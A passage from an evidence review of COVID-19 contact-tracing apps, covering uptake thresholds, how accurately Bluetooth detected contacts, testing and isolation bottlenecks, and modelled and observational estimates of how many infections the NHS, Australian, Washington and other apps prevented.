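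The 95% is far above Oxford's 56%, even though the Oxford team started from a higher R. The difference probably comes from the other measures in the Oxford simulation, such as keeping the over-70s at home and quarantining contacts' households. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* (Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues, 2021) collected more such estimates. In one model, a return to life without distancing required 90 to 95%. In another, control required 40%, and in a third, 30% could be enough if the virus was spreading at a moderate rate. *Effectiveness modelling of digital contact-tracing solutions for tackling the COVID-19 pandemic* sensibly concluded that it is impossible to give an absolute minimum.

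### What happened at 28%

About 28% of people in England and Wales were regularly using the NHS COVID-19 app in late 2020, half of what the Oxford simulation required. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* summarises researchers' two estimates of the app's effect from its launch to the end of December. Each additional percentage point of users reduced cases by 0.8% in a model and by 2.3% in a statistical comparison of neighbouring local authorities. An area with 35% uptake would have had roughly 8% fewer cases than an otherwise similar area with 25% uptake on the first estimate, and 21% fewer on the second.

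These effects are bigger than you might expect from the coverage table, because an extra percentage point of uptake at this level adds only about half a point of coverage. One reason is that each prevented infection also prevents the later infections it would have led to, which adds up over three months.

The estimates have weaknesses. Areas where more people installed the app may also have been more careful in other ways. Several team members, including Fraser, had also worked on the original simulation, so they were checking their own prediction. The estimates also apply to uptake near the levels in England and Wales, so they can't show what an app would do at 2%, the level Croatia's app reached, or whether false confidence would outweigh the benefit there.

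The claim that an app needed 60% uptake to be useful was wrong. The Oxford team's other claim, that lower use would still reduce cases, held up, as did the Institute's report of it. Whether 56% uptake would have suppressed the epidemic under the simulated conditions was never tested, because uptake never got that high. Kahnbach and colleagues found that downloads of 21 national apps in Europe averaged 23% of the population. Downloads were highest in Finland (51%), Ireland (45%) and Iceland (40%), and active use would have been lower.

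A government that took "more than 60%" literally, and could have foreseen real uptake, would have rejected all 21 apps. In England and Wales, it would have rejected an app that, on either estimate, prevented hundreds of thousands of cases by the end of the year. Quartz's download figures for 22 countries include one app above 60%, Qatar's, at 91.8%. People there had to install it or face up to three years in prison. The Institute opposed compulsory apps, so in practice governments could meet its uptake criterion only by doing something it had advised against.

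### Conditional numbers and minimums

The Oxford result was an estimate of how much uptake would be enough to stop the epidemic under specific conditions. People who repeated it tended to drop the conditions first, and then to replace stopping the epidemic with a vaguer goal, such as being "successful" or "effective". Even when the number was quoted correctly, readers could then not tell that 40% uptake might be enough in a country that was also distancing, or that 20% might still be worth having. The Institute's chapter contained the full finding, but a minister who read only the recommendations would have missed it.

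Some minimum uptake may still be reasonable, because an app costs money to build and carries privacy risks, so with very few users it may not be worth having. That minimum depends on how much good each extra user does and how heavily a government weighs the expense and the risks, and it could be far below the uptake that brings R under 1. Nobody could work it out in April 2020, because nobody had measured the benefit. The reviewers could have reported the model's predictions at, say, 20%, 40% and 60% uptake, along with its assumptions, and left GATE to compare those benefits with the risks. Hinch and colleagues had already run the simulation across the whole range.

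## Detecting contacts, warning them in time and getting them to isolate

An app prevents an infection only if several steps all work. Two phones have to register that their owners met. If one owner catches the virus, that person has to take a test and enter the positive result. The other phone then has to show a warning, and its owner has to stay at home before passing the virus on. Pagel (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Christina Pagel*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a system for testing, tracing and isolating is only as good as its weakest link. (Pagel, a professor of operational research at University College London, belonged to Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who gave advice from outside the government's own committees.) The whole sequence can work even less often than its weakest step. If five steps each work 80% of the time, the sequence works 33% of the time.

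The early reviews predicted that Bluetooth would miss real contacts and flag harmless ones, and that an app would need confirmed tests and human tracers to support it. They also predicted that people would be less likely to follow instructions from an app than from a human caller.

### Whether Bluetooth found the right people

A phone estimates its distance from another phone by the strength of the radio signal it receives. The signal weakens with distance, but bodies and bags also weaken it, and metal surfaces reflect it. So two friends with phones in their back pockets can seem far apart, and neighbours separated by a thin wall can seem close.

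Early measurements supported the sceptics' doubts. In 2020 Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin recorded the signals between phones on a tram and applied the warning rules of three national apps to the data. The Swiss and German rules would have sent no warnings at all. The Italian rule flagged half of the phones that had been close enough to count and half of those that hadn't, which is no better than choosing passengers at random. A metal tram is one of the hardest places for Bluetooth, but public transport was also where the apps were supposed to do better than human memory.

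When the government dropped the first NHS app in June 2020, the BBC reported that it had registered about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. Apple and Google's system registered 99% of both, though it was worse at judging distance. The NHS app did miss contacts, as the reviewers had feared, mostly because Apple restricted apps running in the background.

Smittestopp, Norway's first app, did much better. Elmokashfi and colleagues estimated that it detected 80% of contacts between users, and that at least 11% of the close contacts it found were ones human tracers could not have identified. They could work this out because Smittestopp sent its records to a central server. They analysed encounters between phones, so they couldn't tell how many of the owners went on to infect each other.

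The NHS app sent about 1.7 million warnings between its launch in September 2020 and the end of that year, according to a 2021 *Nature* paper by Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, the Oxford-led team behind the main estimates of the app's effect. That was 4.2 warnings for each user who tested positive and agreed to share the result. About 6% of the people warned went on to develop symptoms and test positive. This secondary attack rate, the share of contacts who turn out to be infected, was similar to the rate among close contacts found by human tracers.

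About 6% of people who got a warning had a confirmed infection, roughly 12 times the UK average, since about one person in 200 tested positive in a typical fortnight that November. If the phones had picked out people at random, as on the Dublin tram, the two rates would have been about the same. The true rate of infection among people warned was probably above 6%, because some infected people had no symptoms and others never took a test.

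Bluetooth doesn't explain all of this. People who have just received a warning may be quicker to get a test, and some of them live with the infected person and would have known about the exposure anyway. But the match with human tracers is hard to explain if the app mostly produced noise.

### What seven million contacts showed

The same group, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, later used far more data to test whether the NHS app's risk score predicted infection. The app calculated this score from phone measurements of how long each encounter lasted and roughly how close it was. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, published in *Nature* in 2024, linked the measurements behind 7 million app warnings to whether the person who got each warning later reported a positive test.

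The probability of a confirmed infection initially rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each hour of contact and kept rising over several days. A long encounter at a greater distance carried about the same risk as a short one close up. The median encounter that triggered a warning lasted 0.7 hours, but the typical encounter in which someone caught the virus lasted 6 hours.

Public health rules in many countries counted anyone within two metres for 15 minutes as a close contact. At 1.1% an hour, the risk of infection was about 0.3% after 15 minutes, about 0.8% after the median encounter of 0.7 hours, and perhaps 6% after six hours. The app gave people in all three cases the same instruction to isolate. Households made up about 6% of contacts but 40% of transmissions, so a household contact was about ten times as likely to catch the virus as any other contact.

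The early reviews treated false alarms as measurement errors, in which a phone recorded two people as closer together than they were. But many unnecessary warnings arose because the rule for a close contact included many brief, low-risk encounters. The phones had recorded enough detail to separate 15-minute contacts from six-hour ones, and the app could have asked people in the first group to take a test and only those in the second to stay at home. Officials in 2020 couldn't have set these cutoffs confidently, because nobody had the data yet. Ferretti and colleagues thought that a prepared health service could run this kind of analysis within weeks of a new disease appearing.

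Their results depend on people reporting positive tests, which not everyone did, and several members of the team had helped to design the app. Even so, the prediction about Bluetooth was only partly right. The reviewers correctly predicted that apps that ran into Apple's restrictions would miss contacts, and that many warnings would go to uninfected people. But the warnings were about as informative about risk as a human tracer's judgement.

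### Why COVIDSafe found 17 people

The best evidence against contact-tracing apps comes from Australia. Its app, COVIDSafe, was closely related to Singapore's TraceTogether. Users who tested positive could upload their phone's log to a central server. Tracers in the user's state, rather than the app, would then look through the log and call the contacts to warn them.

Vogt, Haire and colleagues evaluated Australia's COVIDSafe app in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2022. They studied all 619 people over 12 who caught COVID locally in New South Wales between 4 May and 4 November 2020, and compared the contacts that tracers found by interview with those in the app's data. The tracers found more than 25,300 close contacts. Of the infected people, 137 (22%) used the app. It produced 205 contacts, of whom 79 met the definition of a close contact, and the tracers already knew about 62 of them. The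 app therefore found 17 close contacts that the tracers had not, about one for every 1,500 the tracers found.

Low uptake explains part of this. The app could record only contacts between two users, and if contacts used it as often as infected people did, it could have covered about 5% of all close contacts. On that assumption, the 137 infected users had roughly 1,200 close contacts who also had the app, but it picked up only 79. The calculation is rough, because New South Wales also counted as close contacts people who had shared a room for a long time without coming within Bluetooth range, but a gap that large suggests the phones weren't registering each other. In Australian government tests at launch, the connection between two locked iPhones was rated poor.

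Manual tracing also left few contacts for the app to find. New South Wales had fewer than four local cases a day over those six months, and tracers identified an average of about 41 close contacts per case. They interviewed patients with or without the app, so its data reached them after they had done most of the tracing. In Switzerland, according to a study that Pagel cites, tracing caught up to 60% of infected contacts when little virus was circulating and fewer than 25% at the peaks of the epidemic. The evaluation covered a period of few cases, when an app has less to add than at a peak.

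Of the 79 genuine close contacts in COVIDSafe's data, 17 (22%) were new to the tracers, double the share that Elmokashfi and colleagues estimated for Norway. The app was therefore reasonably good at finding people whom patients couldn't name, but it found very few people overall.

| App | Study | Contacts per infected user | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS COVID-19, England and Wales | Real use, late 2020 | 4.2, counting users who agreed to share a result | The phone warned the contact directly |
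| Radar COVID, Spain | Mock epidemic, June to July 2020 | 6.3, counting simulated infections | The phone warned the contact directly |
| COVIDSafe, New South Wales | Real use, May to November 2020 | 1.5, counting all infected users | A tracer checked the log and rang the contact |

These rates have different denominators, so only the large gap between the first two apps and COVIDSafe is informative. Mark Butler, the health minister who shut COVIDSafe down in August 2022, said it had cost A$21 million and found two infected people whom tracers had missed.

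The Australian result supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's advice that an app should add to human tracing. In New South Wales, human tracing was so good that the app added almost nothing. The result is not a reliable guide to exposure notification, which works differently at almost every step.

### Getting a test and entering the result

An app can't warn anyone until an infected user knows they are infected. The Institute sensibly wanted the government to wait until testing was widespread. England had stopped looking for cases in the community on 12 March 2020 because it didn't have enough tests. According to Pagel, everyone with symptoms could get a free test from 28 May, after the first wave had passed.

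The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its seventh report, Module 7, on 19 November 2026, covering testing, tracing and isolation in all four UK nations up to June 2022. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that Britain quickly developed a reliable test in January 2020 but had no coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and that the halt in testing that followed left policymakers with little data on how the virus was spreading. A contact-tracing app launched that spring would have had very few confirmed results to use.

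Welsh ministers had defended their delay in testing people without symptoms by saying that the scientific evidence for such testing was too weak. According to bereaved families quoted in *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”* (McNicholls Vale, 2026), the Inquiry did not accept this and pointed to a lack of resources and preparation. The families, who were otherwise scathing about the Inquiry's report, complained that it drew no consequences from the contradiction. Their account is partisan, but if it is right, ministers used insufficient evidence as an excuse for a shortage of resources and preparation.

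Even when there were enough tests, many infected people never took one. About 35% of them never develop symptoms, and until spring 2021 England mostly tested people with symptoms. In a University College London panel study of more than 70,000 people, 57% of those with symptoms said they had not asked for a test. Pagel treats this as a failure of the system, and it largely was, but the study began in March 2020, ten weeks before most of the public could get a test. Another reason people did not ask is that many did not know the official symptoms. In September 2020, only 49% of people in CORSAIR, a series of surveys for the Department of Health, could name all three (fever, a new cough and a loss of taste or smell). In the national infection survey, about half of the people who tested positive had symptoms that were not on the list.

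If 65% of infected people have symptoms and 43% of those ask for a test, 28% of infections are detected. At that rate, even an app with perfect Bluetooth and universal uptake could not have sent warnings about most infections. Government modellers often assumed, as their best case, that 80% of people with symptoms would get tested and isolate, and an adviser to New Zealand's government recommended that 90% get tested.

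### Confirmed tests or symptoms

The reviews and the Oxford modellers disagreed on whether an app should wait for a test result before warning contacts. Hinch and colleagues had their simulated app act on symptoms to avoid losing even a day. The Institute wanted the app to require a positive test, because otherwise anyone with a cough, or anyone making a malicious report, could send dozens of people home.

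A day's delay in warning contacts matters a lot because people can pass the virus on so soon after catching it. On Pagel's figures, people are most infectious about three days after exposure, around when symptoms start, and by one estimate between a third and a half of all infections come from people who don't have symptoms yet. Suppose someone catches the virus on a Monday, infects a friend on Wednesday and starts coughing on Thursday. The friend will be most infectious on Saturday. If the first person takes a test on Friday and gets the result within a day, the warning arrives on Saturday. But if the result takes three days, the warning arrives on Monday, when the friend has probably already infected others.

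In the week to 14 October 2020, three weeks after the NHS app launched, NHS Test and Trace returned about 15% of in-person test results within 24 hours, and its tracers reached fewer than 60% of the contacts they were looking for. An app removes the time tracers need to phone contacts, though it can't speed up laboratory testing. In Zurich, researchers following infected people and their contacts found that contacts outside the household went into quarantine about a day earlier if the Swiss app had warned them, a useful gain given the timetable above.

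A warning based on symptoms is faster but much less accurate. If one in ten people with a cough and fever has COVID, and 6% of an infected user's contacts become infected, only 0.6% of the people who get a symptom-based warning will be infected. The government's scientific advisers decided against adding to the official list of symptoms in September 2020 for a similar reason. They feared that too many people without COVID would seek tests and have to isolate, though they recognised that this would be less of a problem when the virus was common.

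The first NHS app acted on symptoms, while the second waited for positive tests, as the Institute had wanted. The claim that an app depends on good testing held up, but nobody properly tested whether a symptom-based app would have done better or worse. The first app's trial on the Isle of Wight was short and coincided with the launch of wider testing, so it couldn't settle the question.

### Passing on the result

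After a positive test, the user has to enter the result in the app. Rodríguez, Graña and colleagues studied this step in *A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing* (*Nature Communications*, 2021). In June and July 2020 they staged a mock epidemic on La Gomera, one of the Canary Islands, with Spain's Radar COVID app, which used the Apple and Google system. For four weeks, people who were not ill acted as patients and received the code that a real patient would enter.

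After a big publicity campaign, at least a third of the population had the app. Participants entered their codes fairly reliably and quickly, and each simulated infection led to warnings for about 6.3 close contacts, many of them strangers. This supports Salathé and Cattuto's 2020 argument that phones would detect contacts whom patients couldn't name. But few of the people warned followed up with the health service.

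That last result is hard to interpret. The islanders had heard that the epidemic was a simulation, so ignoring a warning had no consequences, and people might take a real one more seriously. The encouraging figures may be too high for the same reason, since entering a code is easier when it doesn't send your friends and colleagues into ten days of isolation. The experiment is good evidence that the phones worked, but weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real epidemic.

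The NHS app could also warn people about outbreaks at places they had visited. Users could scan a QR code at the door of a pub or restaurant, and health officials could then alert them if there was an outbreak there. On 14 October 2020 a member of the House of Lords asked ministers why only one alert had gone out when venues had registered 1.5 million codes, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Health Protection (Coronavirus, Local COVID-19 Alert Level) (Very High) (England) Regulations 2020* (2020). Bluetooth warnings went out automatically once a user shared a result, but a venue alert had to wait for an overstretched local team to decide that there had been an outbreak.

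### Staying at home

The reviewers thought people would be less likely to obey an app than a human tracer, who can answer questions, explain the reasons and ask whether they need food delivered. Hinch and colleagues had assumed that everyone would at least start isolating.

Survey estimates of how many people isolated varied widely. In the *BMJ* in 2021, Smith, Potts and colleagues reported results from 37 CORSAIR surveys conducted between March 2020 and January 2021. About 43% of people with symptoms in their household said they had isolated fully, although roughly 70% of people said they would in that situation. In an earlier batch of the same surveys, only 11% of contacts identified by Test and Trace had stayed at home for the full 14 days. But when the Office for National Statistics interviewed contacts in 2021, about nine in ten said they had followed the rules throughout. Among people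 who had tested positive, the figure was 86% in May 2021 and 79% in July.

The two sets of surveys sampled different people. CORSAIR included anyone with a cough, many of whom had never taken a test and may have doubted that they had COVID. The statisticians surveyed people whom Test and Trace had already reached and who had agreed to talk to an official interviewer about whether they had broken the law. Among people who had been clearly told to isolate, I expect CORSAIR to understate adherence and the statisticians' surveys to overstate it.

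 The truth for people who got a warning from the app probably lies somewhere between the two.

Neither survey shows whether people followed instructions from the app less than those from a human caller. The app didn't identify its users, so researchers had no list from which to sample the people it had warned. Nobody seems to have made a like-for-like comparison in England, and the reviewers' claim was never properly tested.

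In September 2020 the government made isolation a legal duty, one of several measures described in evidence filed with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Someone who ignored a call from Test and Trace telling them to isolate could be fined £1,000 or more. The duty did not cover app warnings, because the privacy protections that the reviewers had asked for prevented officials from knowing who had received one.

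Another difference was that people on low incomes who couldn't work from home could claim £500 if Test and Trace told them to isolate, but at first they couldn't claim it on the basis of a warning from the app. Richard Machin, a social policy researcher at Nottingham Trent University, told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the systems for the app to refer people for the payment weren't always in place, and that central and local government websites sometimes gave inconsistent information. In June 2021, nine months after the scheme began, a government spokesperson admitted in the Lords that awareness of the support was low (Parallel Parliament, *NHS Test and Trace Debate*, 2021).

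Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026) identifies financial hardship as a significant barrier to isolating. The CORSAIR surveys also found that people in hardship, people in lower-paid groups and key workers were less likely to isolate. In an Israeli survey from early 2020, 94% of people said they would isolate if the state made up their lost wages, compared with fewer than 57% if it didn't. These are stated intentions, and CORSAIR found that behaviour can fall far short of them, but a gap of nearly 40 points is too big to put down to that alone.

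The Module 7 report also found that too little financial and practical support made it harder for people to comply, according to Hits Radio. More accurate Bluetooth detection would not have helped a care worker who couldn't afford to isolate for ten days without pay. Ministers had reason to know at the time that support was inadequate. A cross-party group of MPs demanded more of it after news reports that an internal government assessment had rated the isolation policy's effectiveness as "low to medium", according to March for Change's *Internal assessment shows failing Isolate policy must be fixed*.

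### The pingdemic

In July 2021 the Delta variant was spreading quickly and England was lifting its last restrictions. The NHS app sent 689,313 warnings in England and Wales in the week to 21 July, its highest weekly total. Newspapers called the surge the "pingdemic". Supermarkets, meat processors and car plants reported staff shortages, and the government let some critical workers take daily tests instead of isolating.

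The government gave mixed messages about whether people had to obey the app's warnings. Paul Scully, a business minister, described the app as a tool to help people make informed decisions, and Downing Street replied that isolating was crucial. Both statements were defensible, because the warnings had no legal force but the government still wanted people to follow them.

On 2 August the government changed the app so that, when a user tested positive without symptoms, it looked back two days for contacts instead of five. The Department of Health said it had not altered the app's sensitivity. Two weeks later, fully vaccinated adults no longer had to isolate as contacts, however they had been warned.

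There is little sign that Bluetooth had become less accurate that month, so the episode supports the prediction of mass false alarms less than it first appears to. Infections were very high, people were meeting more, and the app's rule still sent anybody with a brief contact home for up to ten days, though by then most adults had some protection from vaccination. According to the figures from Ferretti and colleagues, most of these people had a small chance of infection. The rule dated from 2020, and officials took several weeks to change it.

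The early reviewers worried that an app would cause needless alarm, but they mostly considered individuals who would isolate unnecessarily. The simulation by Hinch and colleagues came closer to what happened, because it showed large numbers of people in quarantine at once when the app was strict and the virus was common.

### People without a suitable phone

The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked the government to provide human tracers for people without smartphones, and this advice held up. In the October 2020 debate, a peer said that 79% of adults owned smartphones but only 40% of people over 65 did, and that some smartphones couldn't run the app, according to Parallel Parliament. If every smartphone owner had installed the app, it would have covered 16% of contacts between people over 65, compared with 62% of contacts between adults in general. People over 65 were also far more likely to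 die of COVID.

Older people could still benefit indirectly if the app prevented infections among their children and carers. But they could not get a warning themselves, which mattered most for those still going out. According to Hits Radio, the Module 7 report found that digitally excluded groups had trouble using the app, and recommended a single UK-wide system with reliable financial support and clear communication.

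The Inquiry also criticised how little the authorities had measured. In De Souza (2026), *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, the Association of Directors of Public Health, which represents the officials who run local public health teams, agreed that data collection and evaluation had fallen short. It said poor access to real-time data had made it very hard to monitor the effects of measures. That helps to explain why there is good evidence on whether phones detected contacts but so little on what people did after a warning. Phones recorded contacts automatically, but somebody would have had to set up a study to find out how people responded to warnings.

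## How many infections the apps prevented

Researchers can't directly count the infections an app prevented. They have to estimate how many there would have been without it, and they have little data on what people did after a warning. *Exit through the App Store?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's review of April 2020, found insufficient evidence to support contact-tracing apps and judged that their technical limitations and social risks outweighed their value. Whether that judgement was right depends largely on how many infections the apps prevented.

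The most thorough estimates are for the NHS COVID-19 app. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated its effect from its launch on 24 September 2020 to the end of that year. They modelled the effect from the warnings the app had sent, and separately compared areas where many people used the app with neighbouring areas where fewer did.

### Working forward from the warnings

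The model multiplies five numbers for each day. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, set them out when they adapted the method for a longer period:

1. how many people got a warning;
2. what share of them were infected;
3. how much of their infectious period fell between the warning and the moment they would have found out some other way, such as by developing symptoms;
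4. how far the warning reduced their risky contacts, meaning contacts in which they could have infected someone;
5. how many later cases would have followed from each of them without a warning.

The app sent about 1.7 million warnings by the end of December, and about 6% of the people warned, or 102,000, were infected. The team assumed that a warning cut risky contacts by 60% on average, which has the same effect as 61,000 of those infected people cutting out all risky contacts once warned and the rest changing nothing. The central estimate was 284,000 cases prevented, so the timing of the warnings and the later cases must together multiply the 61,000 by about 4.6. If half of the infectious period was still to come, each infected person would have set off about nine further cases without a warning.

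Some of these choices make the estimate lower. The model counts people as infected only if they later entered a positive test in the app, although the Office for National Statistics estimated 1.5 to 3 times as many infections as recorded cases. It also does not attribute to the app anything people did after they had another reason to think they were ill.

The team varied the assumptions and got results from 108,000 to 450,000. That range covers the assumptions the researchers found plausible, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, and the truth could lie outside it if they misjudged one.

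### Comparing neighbouring areas

For the other estimate, Wymant and colleagues sorted the 338 local authorities of England and Wales into five groups by how many cases each had at the start, and compared neighbours only within the same group. They adjusted for poverty, economic output and whether an area was urban or rural. If 30% of people used the app in one district and 25% in a neighbouring district from the same group, and the first district then had fewer cases, the difference counted as evidence that the app prevented infections.

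The area comparison gave an estimate of 594,000 cases prevented, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021) reports that England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in the period. Without the app, there would have been about 2.2 million cases on the model's estimate, a 13% reduction due to the app, or about 2.5 million on the area comparison, a 24% reduction.

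The area comparison doesn't rely on assumptions about how people behaved after a warning. But app users may have been more careful in other ways, and adjusting for poverty doesn't remove that difference. Kendall, a member of the team, wrote that places with more users certainly had fewer cases, but that it was hard to say how much the app contributed.

A change to the app's settings, which Kendall and colleagues call an unintended experiment, helps test whether areas with more app users had fewer cases only because those users were more careful. If so, the change should have made little difference to the comparison between areas. On 29 October 2020 a new version lowered the risk score needed to trigger a warning, and each infected user then set off 2.9 times as many warnings as before. Each extra percentage point of users went with 1.1% fewer cases before the change and 2.7% fewer after it,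 according to *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* (Littlecott, Herd and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review funded by the Royal Society.

It is the best evidence that the app itself prevented cases, but it was a rough experiment. England's second lockdown began a week later, on 5 November, so people's behaviour was changing at the same time. The estimate for the earlier period is also very uncertain (confidence interval 0.04% to 2.1%), so the true increase could have been much larger or smaller than estimated.

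### The first year

Kendall and colleagues ran the model for the app's whole first year, to 24 September 2021. They estimated that its warnings prevented about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). The app sent about 7 million warnings over the year, or about seven for each case prevented and 730 for each death prevented.

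The researchers could not repeat the area comparison because people travelled more between districts once restrictions eased in spring 2021, and the app didn't track where they went. By then, areas also differed in how many people had immunity from vaccination or an earlier infection.

To estimate how many hospital admissions and deaths the app prevented, the team multiplied the prevented cases by the share of recorded cases that ended in hospital or death in each wave. This assumes that app users, and everyone they might have gone on to infect, were typical of England's population. Users had to be at least 16, and older people were less likely to have a phone that could run the app, so the first people spared in each chain of infection were probably less likely than average to die. Kendall and colleagues accept that the assumption is wrong for short chains, but argue that most of the prevented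 cases belong to long chains, which had time to reach all sorts of people.

The app could also handle any number of positive tests, whereas human tracers were limited in number and so reached fewer contacts per case whenever cases rose. The app's warnings remained informative throughout the year. Recently warned users had at least 2.4 times the odds of other users of reporting a positive test, and in May 2021, when the virus was rare, they had 77 times the odds.

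### What the estimates assume

Kendall and colleagues assumed that a warning cut risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived in May 2021 and by 40% afterwards. They had little evidence for these figures. Official surveys suggested that most people obeyed the warnings, but the samples were small, and the team chose lower figures to be cautious. Since the model multiplies its factors, halving the assumed reduction in contacts halves the result.

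Sceptics thought people obeyed much less often. An article on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argued there was no evidence the apps were helping. It cited a government-commissioned study of more than 30,000 people in which only 18% agreed to isolate after a call from a human tracer, and the article's writer expected even fewer to obey an automated message. Replacing the model's 60% with 18% cuts its estimate of cases prevented in 2020 from 284,000 to about 85,000. That is probably too low, because the estimate depends on the overall reduction in risky contacts, and people who don't isolate fully may still cancel a dinner or work from home. Even so, preventing 85,000 cases in 14 weeks would have been a substantial benefit.

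The number of later cases that each prevented infection would have caused is harder to check, and it greatly affects the total. The evaluation of WA Notify, Washington State's exposure notification system, illustrates the size of this effect. In *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024) adapted the Wymant model and published the average value of each factor in three periods. The table shows the results of multiplying these averages.

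| | Alpha, March to June 2021 | Delta, July to November 2021 | Omicron, December 2021 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 28,000 | 162,000 | 899,000 |
| Warned people who were infected | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Those who quarantined | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Onward infections that quarantine came in time to prevent | 40% | 32% | 53% |
| Infections prevented directly | 230 | 460 | 5,900 |
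| Average length of the chain each would have started | 11 | 27 | 7 |
| Infections prevented in total | 2,600 | 12,500 | 41,000 |

The totals add up to about 56,000 infections prevented. Elder and colleagues multiplied the factors day by day and got 64,000, with a range of 35,000 to 92,000. Either way, WA Notify directly prevented only about 6,600 infections. Nearly nine-tenths of the estimated benefit comes from later cases that those infections would have caused.

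The calculation treats each chain of transmission as separate, so it assumes that someone spared when one chain is broken never catches the virus. In a big wave, that person may well catch it from someone else the following week. Elder and colleagues say this probably makes their estimate too high, and Kendall and colleagues mention a similar problem with theirs. The error would be largest in periods like Washington's Omicron wave, when the state recorded 670,000 cases in three months. It would be smaller in England in autumn 2020, when far fewer people were catching the virus and most had not yet had it.

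For the first three months in England and Wales, the area comparison gave more than twice the model's figure of 284,000 infections prevented. Kendall and colleagues offer two explanations. The app may have helped in ways the model leaves out, for instance if users went out less to avoid getting a warning or were safer because infected friends had stayed at home. Or people in areas with many users may have been more careful anyway. Nobody knows how much each contributed, so the model's figure is safer to rely on.

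Most of these evaluators also had a stake in the result. The 2023 NHS paper had authors from Oxford who had worked on the original simulation, from the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app, and from Zühlke Engineering, a company that helped build it. The Washington study also had authors from the state's health department. The evaluators did publish their assumptions and, in the English case, their code, and the agency will share the data with other researchers on request. Littlecott and her co-reviewers, who were not involved in the 2021 area comparison, rated it at moderate risk of bias. That was the best rating they gave any of the 24 observational studies in their review, and they rated 18 at serious risk.

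### Other countries

Apps elsewhere appear to have prevented fewer infections. WA Notify prevented an estimated 64,000, about 6% of the cases the state recorded that year. It took about 17 warnings to prevent one case, compared with seven in England and Wales. Elder and colleagues decided against comparing Washington with states that had no such system because states with and without one also differed in politics, population density and vaccination.

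*The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) used a model with the same components and estimated that the app prevented up to 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021. The Canadian government's own evaluation found that doubts about whether the app worked led fewer people to download it or keep using it.

Researchers in Switzerland found that for every 100 contacts whom human tracers in Zurich sent into quarantine, the SwissCovid app sent about five, and 17% of the people the app sent tested positive, according to *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*. That is nearly three times the rate in England and Wales, where people without symptoms couldn't get a free laboratory test after a warning until spring 2021, so many infections never showed up in the figures. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Swiss phones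 were better at detecting risky encounters.

Germany launched its Corona-Warn-App in June 2020, and people argued from the start about whether it was worth its high cost. More than two years later, *The German COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing App* (Ellmann, Maryschok and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many infections, hospital stays and deaths the app had prevented and assessed whether it had been worth the money. The estimate came too late to be useful except in preparing for the next pandemic.

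France's centralised app had sent just 14 warnings by late June 2020, after 2 million downloads, so it had prevented hardly any infections by then. It ran into the same iPhone restrictions as the first NHS app and Australia's COVIDSafe.

The estimates for England and Wales, Washington, and Canada all come from versions of one model. If that model overestimates onward transmission, all the estimates are too high, so finding a benefit in every place is weaker evidence that apps helped than it seems.

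### Why later reviews stayed cautious

No systematic review from 2023 or later found a settled answer to how many infections the apps prevented. Littlecott and colleagues screened 26,720 titles and kept 25 studies, none of them at low risk of bias. Most of the studies found that testing, tracing and isolation reduced transmission, but the reviewers could not draw firm conclusions about how much.

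Part of the reason is that they counted only real-world measurements as evidence, and so set aside 374 modelling studies. That rule excludes the 284,000 figure, the 1 million figure and the estimates from Washington and Canada. The only evidence on the second NHS app that met their criteria was the area comparison. They also included a study of the first NHS app's trial on the Isle of Wight, where R fell from 1.3 to 0.5, though human tracing and wider testing were introduced there at the same time.

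The rule makes sense for a review of what happened, since a model is only as good as its assumptions. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, another systematic review from 2023, shows the risk of grading models alongside observational studies. It rated the evidence from 14 observational studies as very low certainty and that from 18 models as high certainty. The models agreed that tracing could stop the virus if it was prompt and thorough and people quarantined. A reader who skipped those conditions would have been far too confident in tracing. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a 2024 review of the first 18 months, also includes more models (24) than studies of actual populations (13).

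In the newest synthesis, *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK Health Security Agency and gave priority to studies that compared two groups over the same period. Only five of their 55 priority studies were about COVID, and none of the five evaluated the NHS app. In one, a randomised trial in Cameroon, a tracing app did not find more cases than manual tracing. That app sent a patient's details to a tracing unit, which interviewed the patient and texted the contacts, so the trial provides little evidence about phones that detect contacts automatically.

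Two of the other COVID studies used a technical error that dropped about 16,000 positive cases from England's tracing system in autumn 2020, delaying the tracing of their contacts. Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas that the error affected heavily with areas it barely affected, and estimated that each late referral led to 18.6 more infections over the next six weeks. Findlater and colleagues followed individual contacts and found no effect on how many cases tracers detected, and only a slightly higher chance of going into hospital. The studies measured different things, and Nunns and colleagues rated the one by Fetzer and Graeber as stronger. Still, given how differently experts read the same natural experiment, it is not surprising that reviewers wouldn't put a number on the effect of contact tracing.

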